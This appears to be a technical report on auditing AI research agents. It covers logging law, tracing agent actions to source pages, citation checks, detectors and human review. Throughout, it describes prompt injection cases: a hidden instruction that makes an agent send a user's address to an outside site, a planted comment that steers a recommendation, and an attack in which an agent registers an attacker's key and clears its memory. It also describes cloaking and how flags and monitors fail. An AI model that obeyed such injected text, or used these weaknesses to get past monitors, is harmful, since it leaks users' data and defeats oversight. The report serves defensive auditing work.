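The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a post on a security company's blog, interprets "automatic" as ruling out logs that a person has to start or export by hand. On that reading, a harness log would qualify, unlike a reviewer's notes.

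None of these three duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

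The amendment may narrow the logging articles, though it did not rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission can limit a range of duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in certain products where other EU law already gives equal protection. Developers also have little technical guidance so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has come out.

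The water filter agent would probably not count as high-risk even after 2027, but an agent that researches job applicants online probably would. For the latter, Article 12 sets a general requirement to record events but does not mention stored copies of web pages. A company could therefore meet a narrow reading of the duty by logging each address and time, and still be unable to show what its agent had read about an applicant.

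Some related rules already apply. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but it mainly concerns documentation of the models, not records of what an agent did in a particular run. The Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data it needs to check their compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting its logs during an investigation, but it would not recover pages that the harness never saved. EU data protection law also covers any personal data in a log, so a company that keeps snapshots needs a lawful reason to hold them and a time limit for doing so.

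## Tracing an action or a claim back to a page

The source log for the water filter run lists 40 pages, most of which had little effect on what the agent did. An auditor has to find the few that mattered, and a page can matter in more than one way.

### Support, derivation and cause

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues describe a run as a provenance graph. Each node is either content, such as a page, claim or tool argument, or an event, such as a search or tool call. Each edge is labelled with one of nine relations. For an auditor, the most useful distinction is between support, derivation and cause.

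| Relation | Question | How an auditor settles it | Page 17 and the form | Page 23 and the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | If the page is true, does it give a reason to accept the claim? | Compare the two texts | No | Yes |
| Derivation | Is the content a copy, summary or translation of something on the page? | Compare the texts and follow the content through the trace | Yes, for the form's destination | Yes, if the report repeats the comment |
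| Cause | Would the result have been different without the page? | Run the agent again without the page | Yes | Unknown until someone tests it |

Page 17 caused the agent to send the user's address, and the form's destination came from that page. Nothing on the page gives a reason to think that the user wanted the address sent. The page also doesn't support any claim in the report, so an auditor who checks only the report's citations would never look at it.

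A page can also have one of these relations to a claim without having the others. A data sheet may support the claim that a filter removes lead without having caused the claim to appear in the report, because five other pages say the same. If a page says that a filter lasts six months and the report says twelve, the claim derives from the page but the page does not support it. Support also does not make a claim true, since the planted comment on page 23 supports the recommendation just as an honest comment would.

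The survey distinguishes two causal relations, one for whether a step happens and one for how the agent carries it out. The first applies to page 17, which made the agent send a form it would not otherwise have sent. If the page had only changed the destination of a form the agent was about to send anyway, the second relation would apply.

No log, however detailed, can establish that a page supports a claim or caused an action. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend step-level logging, with the money saved spent on replay tools and clear rules for judging support. The rules must state in advance how strong the support has to be, or two auditors will reach different answers from the same texts.

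### Checking citations

The survey defines two ways a citation can go wrong. For a page d and a claim c,

citation error: cited(d, c) and not supported(d, c)

attribution gap: supported(d, c) and not cited(d, c)

A citation error occurs when the agent cites a page that does not support the claim, and an attribution gap occurs when it fails to cite a page that does.

*ReportBench* (2025) describes a typical automated check for citation errors. A language model lists a report's cited statements, a program fetches each cited page, and the model finds the closest passage and compares it with the statement. An auditor with a source log can use the stored snapshots instead of fetching the pages again. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. A report with six fully supported claims, two partly supported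 and two unsupported would average 0.4.

Measured citation accuracy varies widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on the 100 tasks of *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that the best system scored only 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity.

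*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found even lower rates. The study gave 14 models a search tool and a set of research questions, then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the percentage of links that passed each check for some of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
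|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually accept the citation, even when the page does not contain the cited fact.

Part of the gap from *DeepResearch Bench* probably comes from stricter scoring. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. Their judge also fails claims it is uncertain about. The models they tested are no longer the newest, so current agents may do better.

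As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links stayed valid and relevant. The team attributes the drop to information overload. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

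With error rates this high, an unsupported claim is weak evidence of an attack. If the report gives twelve months and the snapshot gives six, the mistake arose inside the agent, and the auditor must then find where. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this for systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. They compare each agent's output with its input so that they don't blame it for errors it inherited. Their method separates invented content from three citation faults: relying on uncited notes, dropping citations altogether and keeping too few of them.

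They applied it to three open-source research systems, using 20 tasks. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, but most other agents did much worse. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent, which writes the report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final text. About 31% of its errors were invented content, and the rest were citation faults. Telling the main agent not to use uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of other agents' notes raised the share of properly supported claims by about five percentage points.

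The automated verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so an auditor should check each verdict before relying on it.

### Following an action backwards

The simplest way to trace an action is to search the snapshots for the values in the tool call. If the address of the outside site that received the form appears only on page 17, the auditor has a strong lead within seconds. The same search works for an unusual brand name in a report. It works badly for a common name that appears on a dozen pages, and it fails if the agent paraphrased or decoded the text.

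An audit should also check what else the page led the agent to do, since the form may not be the only damage. Li and colleagues divide an audit into four queries on a graph of the run. In the water filter case, the auditor would start from the form, trace back to page 17, then trace forward to see whether the agent also saved a note or passed the text to another agent. The last query checks the attributes on that path, such as whether the source was trusted and whether the user had authorised the action.

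Some attacks leave no shared values to match. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. An injection on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key, read the user's email, verify the account and clear its own working memory. The commands to read email and clear memory take no arguments, so no string connects them to the page or to each other. The agent also keeps working on the user's task, so the attacker's steps are mixed in with legitimate ones.

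AgentTracer uses a language model to read the reasoning that the agent wrote before each tool call and link the call to the content that prompted it. It then checks each call's action, target and any constraints, such as a spending limit, against the user's request. Starting from the suspicious action, it works backwards through the calls that fail this check until it reaches outside content. In the water filter run, the request allows the agent to submit forms, but the outside site is not a permitted target, and AgentTracer traces the submission back to page 17.

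The team hid logs of successful attacks among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer found the injection's entry point in 94 of 100 attacks, while seven other methods found it in 40 to 76. OpenAI's Codex, reading the logs without a graph, found it in 70, and the team's reproduction of the graph by Li and colleagues found it in 43. In a separate test, AgentTracer's accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when calls were linked only by their order in time.

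Each of these audits began with an action that the team already knew was part of an attack. Agents can also depart from the user's request without an attack, as they did in 25 of the 394 steps examined in 100 logs with no injection. Yao and colleagues did not measure how often AgentTracer would attribute such a mistake to a page. AgentTracer also depends on the model's stated reasoning, which is weak evidence according to the survey. It covers only attacks that lead to tool calls, so it would not help with the comment on page 23.

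### Attributing an output to passages

Another family of methods starts from a piece of output, such as the sentence recommending a brand, and scores each passage in the model's input by how much it contributed. Let O be the output, I the instruction and T the set of passages. The two simplest scores for passage i are

single text: p(O | I, Tᵢ)

leave one out: p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without Tᵢ)

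The single-text score is the probability that the model would produce the same output from one passage alone. The leave-one-out score is how much the probability of that output drops when the passage is removed.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) combines these two scores with a third that accounts for passages in combination. To save time, it scores groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until only single passages remain.

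*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights instead. Most words in a passage receive little attention even when the passage matters, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead the model to the same answer. To reduce this effect, AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

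The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In one test, a long document contained five copies of an injected instruction to give a wrong answer. In the other, five false documents supported a wrong answer. Each method had to name the five passages most responsible for the model's answer, and the table shows the percentage of planted passages it found.

| Method | Injected instructions | False documents | Seconds per output, injected instructions |
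|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 16–22 | 62–74 | 2–3 |
| Leave one out | 13–18 | 24–34 | 182–464 |
| Single text | 77–83 | 75–87 | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | 77–84 | 79–89 | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | 78–85 | 89–96 | 19–44 |

The percentages for injected instructions could not reach 100, because the five copies often overlapped more than five passages. Nearly every passage AttnTrace named in that test was planted. With a single injected instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the planted passages, but it still named five passages each time, most of them harmless. An auditor who does not know how many pages an attacker planted should expect some harmless ones on the shortlist.

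Asking the model to cite its sources worked poorly, and an attacker can make the results worse. GPT-4o identified 54% to 66% of the planted passages when asked to cite them, but only 33% to 40% when the injected text included an instruction not to cite them.

The good results for false documents matter for research agents because these methods do not look for commands, so they could identify page 23, which an injection detector would not flag. The passages AttnTrace identified also affected the output. In a test with three copies of each injection, deleting the five passages it identified cut the success rates of various attacks from 57–86% to 1–3%.

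Like attention tracking, AttnTrace needs access to the model's internals. An auditor without that access can run an open model on the same input, but the scores measure what influenced the open model, which may have processed the page differently. Each of these tests also covers only one output from one input, so for a research agent, the auditor has to pick the step that produced the recommendation and recover the model's full input at that step.

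Even with the right page, an auditor may struggle to find the injected words in it. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits the text wherever its meaning shifts sharply, then uses a version of the *DataSentinel* detector to find segments containing instructions. Attackers often follow an instruction with material for the model to work on, so PromptLocate also marks later segments that do not fit the surrounding text. On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, 86% to 98% of the text it marked was injected, and it found 73% to 96% of all the injected text. It took about 11 seconds per sample on a modest graphics card, but the samples with detailed timings had only 76 and 356 words, far fewer than most web pages.

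PromptLocate remained fairly accurate when attackers shuffled or split the injected text to evade it. But it runs only after a detector has flagged the page, so it can't locate an injection that the detector misses. It would suit page 17 but not page 23, which contains no instruction to find.

### Replaying the run without a page

Attribution scores suggest which pages mattered, and a replay tests it. The auditor runs the agent many times with page 23 and many times without it, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the agent recommends the brand in 12 of 20 runs with the page and in 1 of 20 without it. The estimated effect is

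12/20 − 1/20 = 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55

The comment changed the recommendation in roughly half of the runs. With so few runs, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.75, but it is very unlikely to be zero. An honest, detailed review could have the same effect, so this result does not show that anyone planted the comment.

Testing all 40 pages this way takes 800 runs with one page removed, plus the 20 runs with every page. It also produces false leads, because even if the other 39 pages had no effect, about one of them would appear by chance to have an effect of 0.25 or more. An auditor can avoid most of these runs by using an attribution method to pick five pages and testing only those, which takes 100 runs plus the original 20.

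When replaying an action, the harness should record tool calls without carrying them out, or each replay of page 17 could send the user's address again. Removing a harmless page may also stop the agent from submitting the form, for example if that page led the agent to page 17. Replay methods can therefore name legitimate steps as possible sources of an attack, and Yao and colleagues criticise them for this.

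*AttriGuard* (2026) proposes checking what caused each tool call while the agent is still running, rather than checking whether the page text looks suspicious.

### When later searches change

Removing a page can change what a research agent searches for next. Without page 23, the agent may never search for the brand and so never open five other pages that mention it. The effect of 0.55 then includes those five pages as well as the comment. On the live web, pages and search rankings also change between runs, which adds differences unrelated to page 23.

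Frozen snapshots fix part of this, because a harness that serves stored copies gives every replay the same text from the same page. The auditor can also give the model the original 40 pages, minus page 23, and ask it only to write the report. Suppose it recommends the brand in 8 of 20 such runs, a rate of 0.40. The comment's direct effect on the writing is then 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the other 0.35 came through the searches it prompted. Pan and colleagues used a similar approach to study *FORGE*, reusing saved lists of subtasks while changing the evidence.

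The snapshots don't include pages that the original run never opened. If removing page 23 sends the agent to a new site, the harness has to fetch that site live or return nothing, and either choice can affect the result. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in their agenda-seeding experiment by building a closed collection of pages with its own search engine, so they could compare runs with and without the attacker's pages under the same conditions. An auditor investigating a real incident rarely has such a collection.

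### When two pages agree

Removing one page at a time also fails when two pages make the same claim. Suppose page 31 has a second planted comment praising the brand:

| Pages removed | Runs that recommend the brand | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Page 23 | 11 of 20 | 0.05 |
| Page 31 | 12 of 20 | 0 |
| Both | 1 of 20 | 0.55 |

Each page looks harmless when removed alone because the other still influences the agent. Leave-one-out scoring did badly in the TracLLM tests for the same reason, because deleting one of five copies of an instruction changed little. An attacker who plants several pages to fake agreement therefore also makes each page harder to trace.

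Removing pages in groups solves this, but testing all 780 possible pairs among 40 pages would take 15,600 runs. Choosing groups that have something in common, such as the same brand, author or site, takes fewer runs. If six pages mention the brand, the auditor can remove all six and then put them back one at a time, which takes 140 runs in total. Putting back either page 23 or page 31 alone would restore the recommendation.

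Putting each page back on its own has the opposite weakness, because it can miss pages that have an effect only together. For example, one page might invent a test for filters and another might report that the brand passed it. In a TracLLM experiment with injected instructions that worked only as a pair, scoring each text alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles both cases by averaging a page's effect over every order in which the pages could be added. Pages 23 and 31 can be added in two orders. If page 23 comes first, it raises the rate of recommendations from 0.05 to 0.60. If it comes after page 31, it raises the rate only from 0.55 to 0.60. Its Shapley value is therefore

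½ × (0.60 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.60 − 0.55) = 0.30

The same calculation gives page 31 a value of 0.25, so the two pages share the total effect of 0.55. For 40 pages, an exact calculation would need results for about a trillion combinations. Researchers instead sample a small number of orders, but even that is slow when the input is long. With 20 sampled orders, the Shapley method in the TracLLM tests averaged 28 to 71 minutes per output for long documents with injected instructions, depending on the dataset. For the false documents, where the input was much shorter, it took about 3 to 5 minutes. In both cases it only rescored a fixed piece of text, without rerunning an agent.

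## Flagging sources for human review

A flag is a mark on a logged source showing that the page may contain an attack and that someone should check it. An auditor who traces a leak back to the page that caused it already knows that something went wrong. When nobody knows, as is often the case, a flag gives people a reason to open the log.

### From flag to decision

Detectors raise some of the flags, including the one on page 17. The harness can also apply simple rules to the trace. When an agent sends a form to a site the user never mentioned, one rule might flag the last few pages it read. Another might flag a page if the agent's next search is for a brand that only that page has named. The second rule could catch page 23, which a detector would almost certainly pass. Users can raise flags too, when a recommendation looks odd.

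The reviewer may have only a minute or two per flag, so the review screen should open with the evidence that is most likely to settle the case:

| What the reviewer sees | Page 17 | Page 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged passage | An instruction to send the user's address to an outside site | A comment praising one brand |
| Position | In text that styling hides from visitors | In a visible forum thread |
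| Possible writer | Whoever controls the page | Any member of the forum |
| What the agent did next | Sent the address to that site | Searched for the brand and later recommended it |

This is nearly enough for page 17, because the passage is hidden and the agent's next action matches it. For page 23, the reviewer still has to find out whether the comment is honest, perhaps by checking the account's other posts or independent tests of the filter. The screen should also separate a source's influence on an action from its support for a claim, as Wang and colleagues do.

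The reviewer then has several options, and may need more than one:

| Decision | What it achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the source | Takes the page, and any notes made from it, out of the run | Searches that the page has already prompted |
| Rerun the task without the source | Produces a report free of that page's influence | Actions the agent has already taken |
| Revoke access | Stops the agent from using the user's accounts | Data that has already gone out |
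| Report the site | Lets the owner or a moderator remove the text | Copies on other sites |

None of these brings back the address, but the company can tell the user and search its logs for other runs that opened page 17. For page 23, the reviewer would probably rerun the comparison and send the snapshot to the forum's moderators. A correct flag may need no response, since many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public sites were meant to deter scrapers or expose bots.

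The log should also include the reviewer's decision. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording approvals and waivers, with their reasons and scope, alongside the technical events. If a reviewer allows a supplier's site even though its code contains an instruction to scrapers, and an agent later leaks data to that site, the company can check the log to see who allowed it and why.

### Review during a run and afterwards

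A reviewer who gets the flag while the agent is still working can stop the form before the address leaves. The agent has to wait for an answer, however, and the reviewer is usually the user, who wanted to hand the job over in the first place. False flags are expensive here. If the harness paused whenever a detector flagged a page, and the detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, the share of harmless 40-page runs with at least one pause would be

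1 − (1 − 0.0135)^40 ≈ 42%

This assumes that errors on different pages are independent. If GPT-6 Astra were the detector, nearly every run would stop, because it wrongly flags 14.32% of harmless HTML pages.

Pausing on actions rather than pages causes fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a system for a coding agent. A classifier compares each potentially risky action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the pages the agent read, so injected text cannot influence it directly. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. The harness stops the agent and consults the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

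Review after the run cannot prevent the agent's actions. However, the reviewer has the complete trace, can replay the run without the flagged page, and keeps nobody waiting. This suits research agents, because a wrong report usually does its damage when someone acts on it. A company can hold a report back until a reviewer has dealt with its flags, though this delays the report.

### Why most flags are false

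Attacked pages are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false flags. If r is the detector's recall, f its false-positive rate and p the share of pages that contain an attack, the share of flags that are true is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If a company's agents read 40,000 pages a day and 1 in 1,000 contains an injection, they read 40 attacked pages and 39,960 harmless ones each day. The table applies the rates that Chen and colleagues measured on HTML pages. Their scores imply a recall of 97.9% for BrowseSafe-Guard, their small trained detector.

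| Detector | True flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 39 | 540 | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 1,610 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39 | 5,720 | 0.7% |

At two minutes per flag, BrowseSafe-Guard would create about 19 hours of reviewing a day, and GPT-6 Astra about 190.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1 attack in 1,000 pages. If 1 page in 100 contained an attack, 42% of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags would be true. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, about eight pages in a million, reviewers would check about 1,700 false flags for each true one. Agents probably encounter injections more often than a crawler does.

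In a rough check from real use, the panel of models in *BrowseSafe++* confirmed only 5.3% of the 1.09 million candidate pages. Some candidates had only matched a text pattern, but even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, the panel would have confirmed only about a tenth of the classifier's flags.

Detectors that examine what the agent did, rather than what it read, have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) scored the traces of finished sessions. One of its detectors would rank a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were true was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all came from the benchmark's harder examples.

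The same team tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for having a language model check whether each action serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model and attacks again in 2% of sessions, about 32% of the alerts would be true on one benchmark and 5% on another. A company therefore can't predict its reviewers' workload from a published score and has to measure it on its own logs. In the 11 earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, far more than most companies are likely to see.

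A second automatic check can remove many false flags before they reach a person. If GPT-6 Astra rechecked only the 579 pages that BrowseSafe-Guard flagged, and the two detectors made mistakes independently, about 38 true flags and 77 false ones would remain, so a third of the flags sent for review would be correct. The detectors probably make mistakes on some of the same pages, which would make the gain smaller.

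Anthropic tested a classifier that checks an agent's actions in two steps. The first step gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons at length about anything the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second step cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of harmful actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped the user's request, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

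Most true flags will not involve a successful attack either. Unrevised injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so 40 attacked pages would lead to perhaps one or two successes a day at most. Reviewers should therefore begin with flags where the agent's later actions match the flagged passage, which would put page 17 first.

### Choosing pages to check

A reviewer who opens only flagged pages will rarely see manipulation that contains no instructions, because detectors seldom flag it. Checking some unflagged pages at random can catch some of it, but will usually miss it in any one run. If one of 40 sources is planted, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of checking the planted one. With two planted sources, the chance of checking at least one is about 24%.

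Random checks work better across many runs. In the WARP attack, one planted comment reaches everyone whose agent retrieves the same forum thread. If 20 runs include the thread and reviewers check five random pages from each, the chance that at least one reviewer opens it is

1 − (1 − 0.125)^20 ≈ 93%

The reviewer still has to recognise the comment as planted.

Random checks also show how much the detectors miss, but the sample has to be large. Reviewers who find no attacks in 3,000 random unflagged pages can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged pages contain one.

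Risk-based selection focuses human review on the pages where an attack would matter most. A page deserves more attention if strangers can write on it, if it is the only source for an important claim, if the agent changed direction after reading it, or if an attribution method gives it a high score.

Suppose these signs mark eight of the 40 pages as high risk, and the planted page is among the eight 80% of the time. A reviewer who checks five of the eight will include it with probability

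0.8 × 5/8 = 50%

That is four times the chance from checking at random, but the improvement depends on the 80%, which is an invented figure. If the signs were worthless, the planted page would be among the eight only 20% of the time, and the chance of checking it would fall to 12.5%. An attacker who knows the signs can also choose pages that lack them. Reserving one of the five checks for a random page outside the high-risk group lowers the chance from 50% to about 41% in this example, but it gives every page some chance of being checked.

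### How people approve an agent's actions

Someone who sees many alerts, nearly all of them harmless, tends to stop reading them. Security staff call this alert fatigue, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has some of the clearest figures on it for agents. Users of the coding agent approve 97% of requests to run commands or take similar actions. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

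A controlled test gives stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

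Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the participants were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. They were also not security analysts, who may stay attentive for longer. Even so, a detection rate near 5% after 50 requests is a reason for caution about giving reviewers hundreds of mostly false flags a day.

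Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and searching the web. Each person did three tasks and afterwards answered whether anything had seemed unusual. The participants received one of three kinds of warning:

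| Warning | Sensed a problem | Correctly described the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | Not compared here |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The interrupting alert helped most where people could easily check the result. In the web-search task, the share of people who sensed a problem rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. In the travel-planning task, where checking meant comparing several options, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

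These percentages are uncertain because the paper gives the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, and only about a third of each group did any one task. Every task also contained an attack, so the study couldn't show whether false alarms would make people trust the alerts less. Some people who received reminders or alerts and still missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

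People also miss hostile text when they do the task themselves. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people ordinary web tasks, such as booking a flight, on altered pages. One alteration was a privacy policy containing malicious commands. Thirty-eight people accepted the policy, and 35 went on to enter sensitive information that the task did not need. The information belonged to a made-up person, which may have made participants less careful. Still, few people read privacy policies closely, and a reviewer who receives a whole page instead of the flagged passage could overlook an instruction in the same way.

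Supervision can prevent harm even when the supervisor doesn't recognise a trick. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative web design, 22 people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could stop the recording when they disagreed with the agent. When supervising the agent, they avoided 10 of the 16 manipulations more often than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

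Yet they reported noticing fewer manipulations while supervising. Several looked only at the item the agent chose and ignored the rest of the page. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, without knowing that the page was manipulative. Operator also accounts for some of the improvement, since it avoided most of the manipulations in the researchers' own tests. Their reasons for stopping tasks suggest that a reviewer of page 17 may notice an unexpected destination for the form more easily than the hidden instruction behind it.

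### Reading a finished trace

Reviewing a run after it ends removes the time pressure, but errors are still hard to spot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that displays its steps as text and screenshots. The errors were ordinary mistakes, not attacks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer, despite the person's supervision. In another task, a participant believed the step-by-step text, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, when the cart contained only two.

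The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, more with a summary built around citations, and the most with a list of the task's requirements. People who missed an error often defended the answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, but the process can look just as reasonable when the agent has followed an injected instruction.

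The team used these results to build a new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. A company that measured only speed and reviewers' confidence would have judged the new display a clear success.

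Reviewers are also poor judges of how well they are doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with a coding agent, began with 12 participants describing their everyday use of AI. They often did not notice when their oversight lapsed.

None of these experiments asked people to search a source log for planted pages. Someone reviewing a log has the snapshot and can take more time than someone approving commands, but has to judge writing that may contain no error or instruction. A company can measure how well its reviewers do by adding snapshots of known attacks to their queue, much as the testers in Anthropic's study received a dangerous command among routine ones. The test pages should include comments like the one on page 23, because otherwise the test will measure only how well reviewers find instructions.

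## Attacks that a source log does not reveal

Some attacks would get past even a careful reviewer with a complete source log. An audit can fail because the harness never recorded the evidence, and better logging fixes only this problem. An audit can also fail because the reviewer did not recognise the evidence, or recognised it only after the harm was done.

The table assumes a log with a snapshot of every page the agent fetched.

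| Attack | What the log shows | Could a reviewer tell? | Further record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloaking that adds text | The page as the agent received it | Yes, from the snapshot, but not from the live page | A browser's copy from the same moment |
| Cloaking that removes text | A normal page | No | A browser's copy from the same moment |
| Page changed after the visit | The earlier text | Yes, from the snapshot | A dated copy that an outsider holds |
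| Planted opinion | An ordinary comment or review | Rarely | Older snapshots of the same page |
| Correct citation to a planted page | A page that supports the claim | Not by checking the citation | Who could write on each supporting page |
| Planted text in a search result | Nothing, if the agent never opened the page | No | The full search response |
| Malicious browser extension | The agent's page visits, but not who ordered them | Rarely | The origin of every command |
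| Poisoned memory | Nothing from the attacker in the current run | No | The source of every stored note |
| Dishonest sub-agent or search provider | At most, the material it returned | Rarely | The sub-agent's own trace, or a second provider's results |
| Text aimed at a model that summarises the log | The text itself | Yes, if a person reads the snapshot | The summarising model's input and output |
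| Action completed during the run | The page and the action | Yes, but too late | None, because only a check before the action would help |

### Pages that look clean to the reviewer

The site behind page 17 might send the hidden instruction only to AI agents. A reviewer who opened the address in an ordinary browser would then see a harmless page about water filters and might dismiss the flag as a false alarm. A site can recognise an agent by the name in its requests, its network address, technical details such as whether it runs scripts, or its behaviour. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) described this technique, called cloaking, as a way to deliver injections to AI agents, but Luo and colleagues found no study of it among the 34 they reviewed.

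Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites do this. Their program, PARALLAX, requests each page as the Chrome browser and under 15 other identities, most of them the names of AI agents, search engines and other bots. It makes the Chrome request three times: at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. The first and last copies show how much the page changes by itself, for example because its headlines rotate. If p is the agent's copy and r₁ and r₂ are those two browser copies, the score is

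Δ = min[δ(p, r₁), δ(p, r₂)] − δ(r₁, r₂)

where δ is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts that share no run of five words. If the browser copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the nearer one by 0.12, Δ is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05. A short instruction on a long page would hardly change Δ, so PARALLAX also counts text that appears in neither browser copy.

The browser copy from the random point measures the false-alarm rate, since the site has no reason to treat that request differently. A simple comparison with one browser copy flagged this random-point copy on 7.2% of sites. The same comparison flagged the AI agents' copies on 7.7% to 8.9% of sites, so most of those flags could have been noise. PARALLAX cut the false alarms to 0.9% of sites and found 97% of the changes the team planted on test pages.

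Of 4,705 popular sites, 74% sent the same page to a browser and to a request labelled ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's fetcher uses. Another 21% refused the request, and 5% returned an altered page. Most of the alterations were probably not aimed at AI, since an unknown bot also got an altered page on 2.9% of sites. Only four sites sent AI agents text written for AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents pages with a bank's sponsored copy, which neither browsers nor Google's search crawler received.

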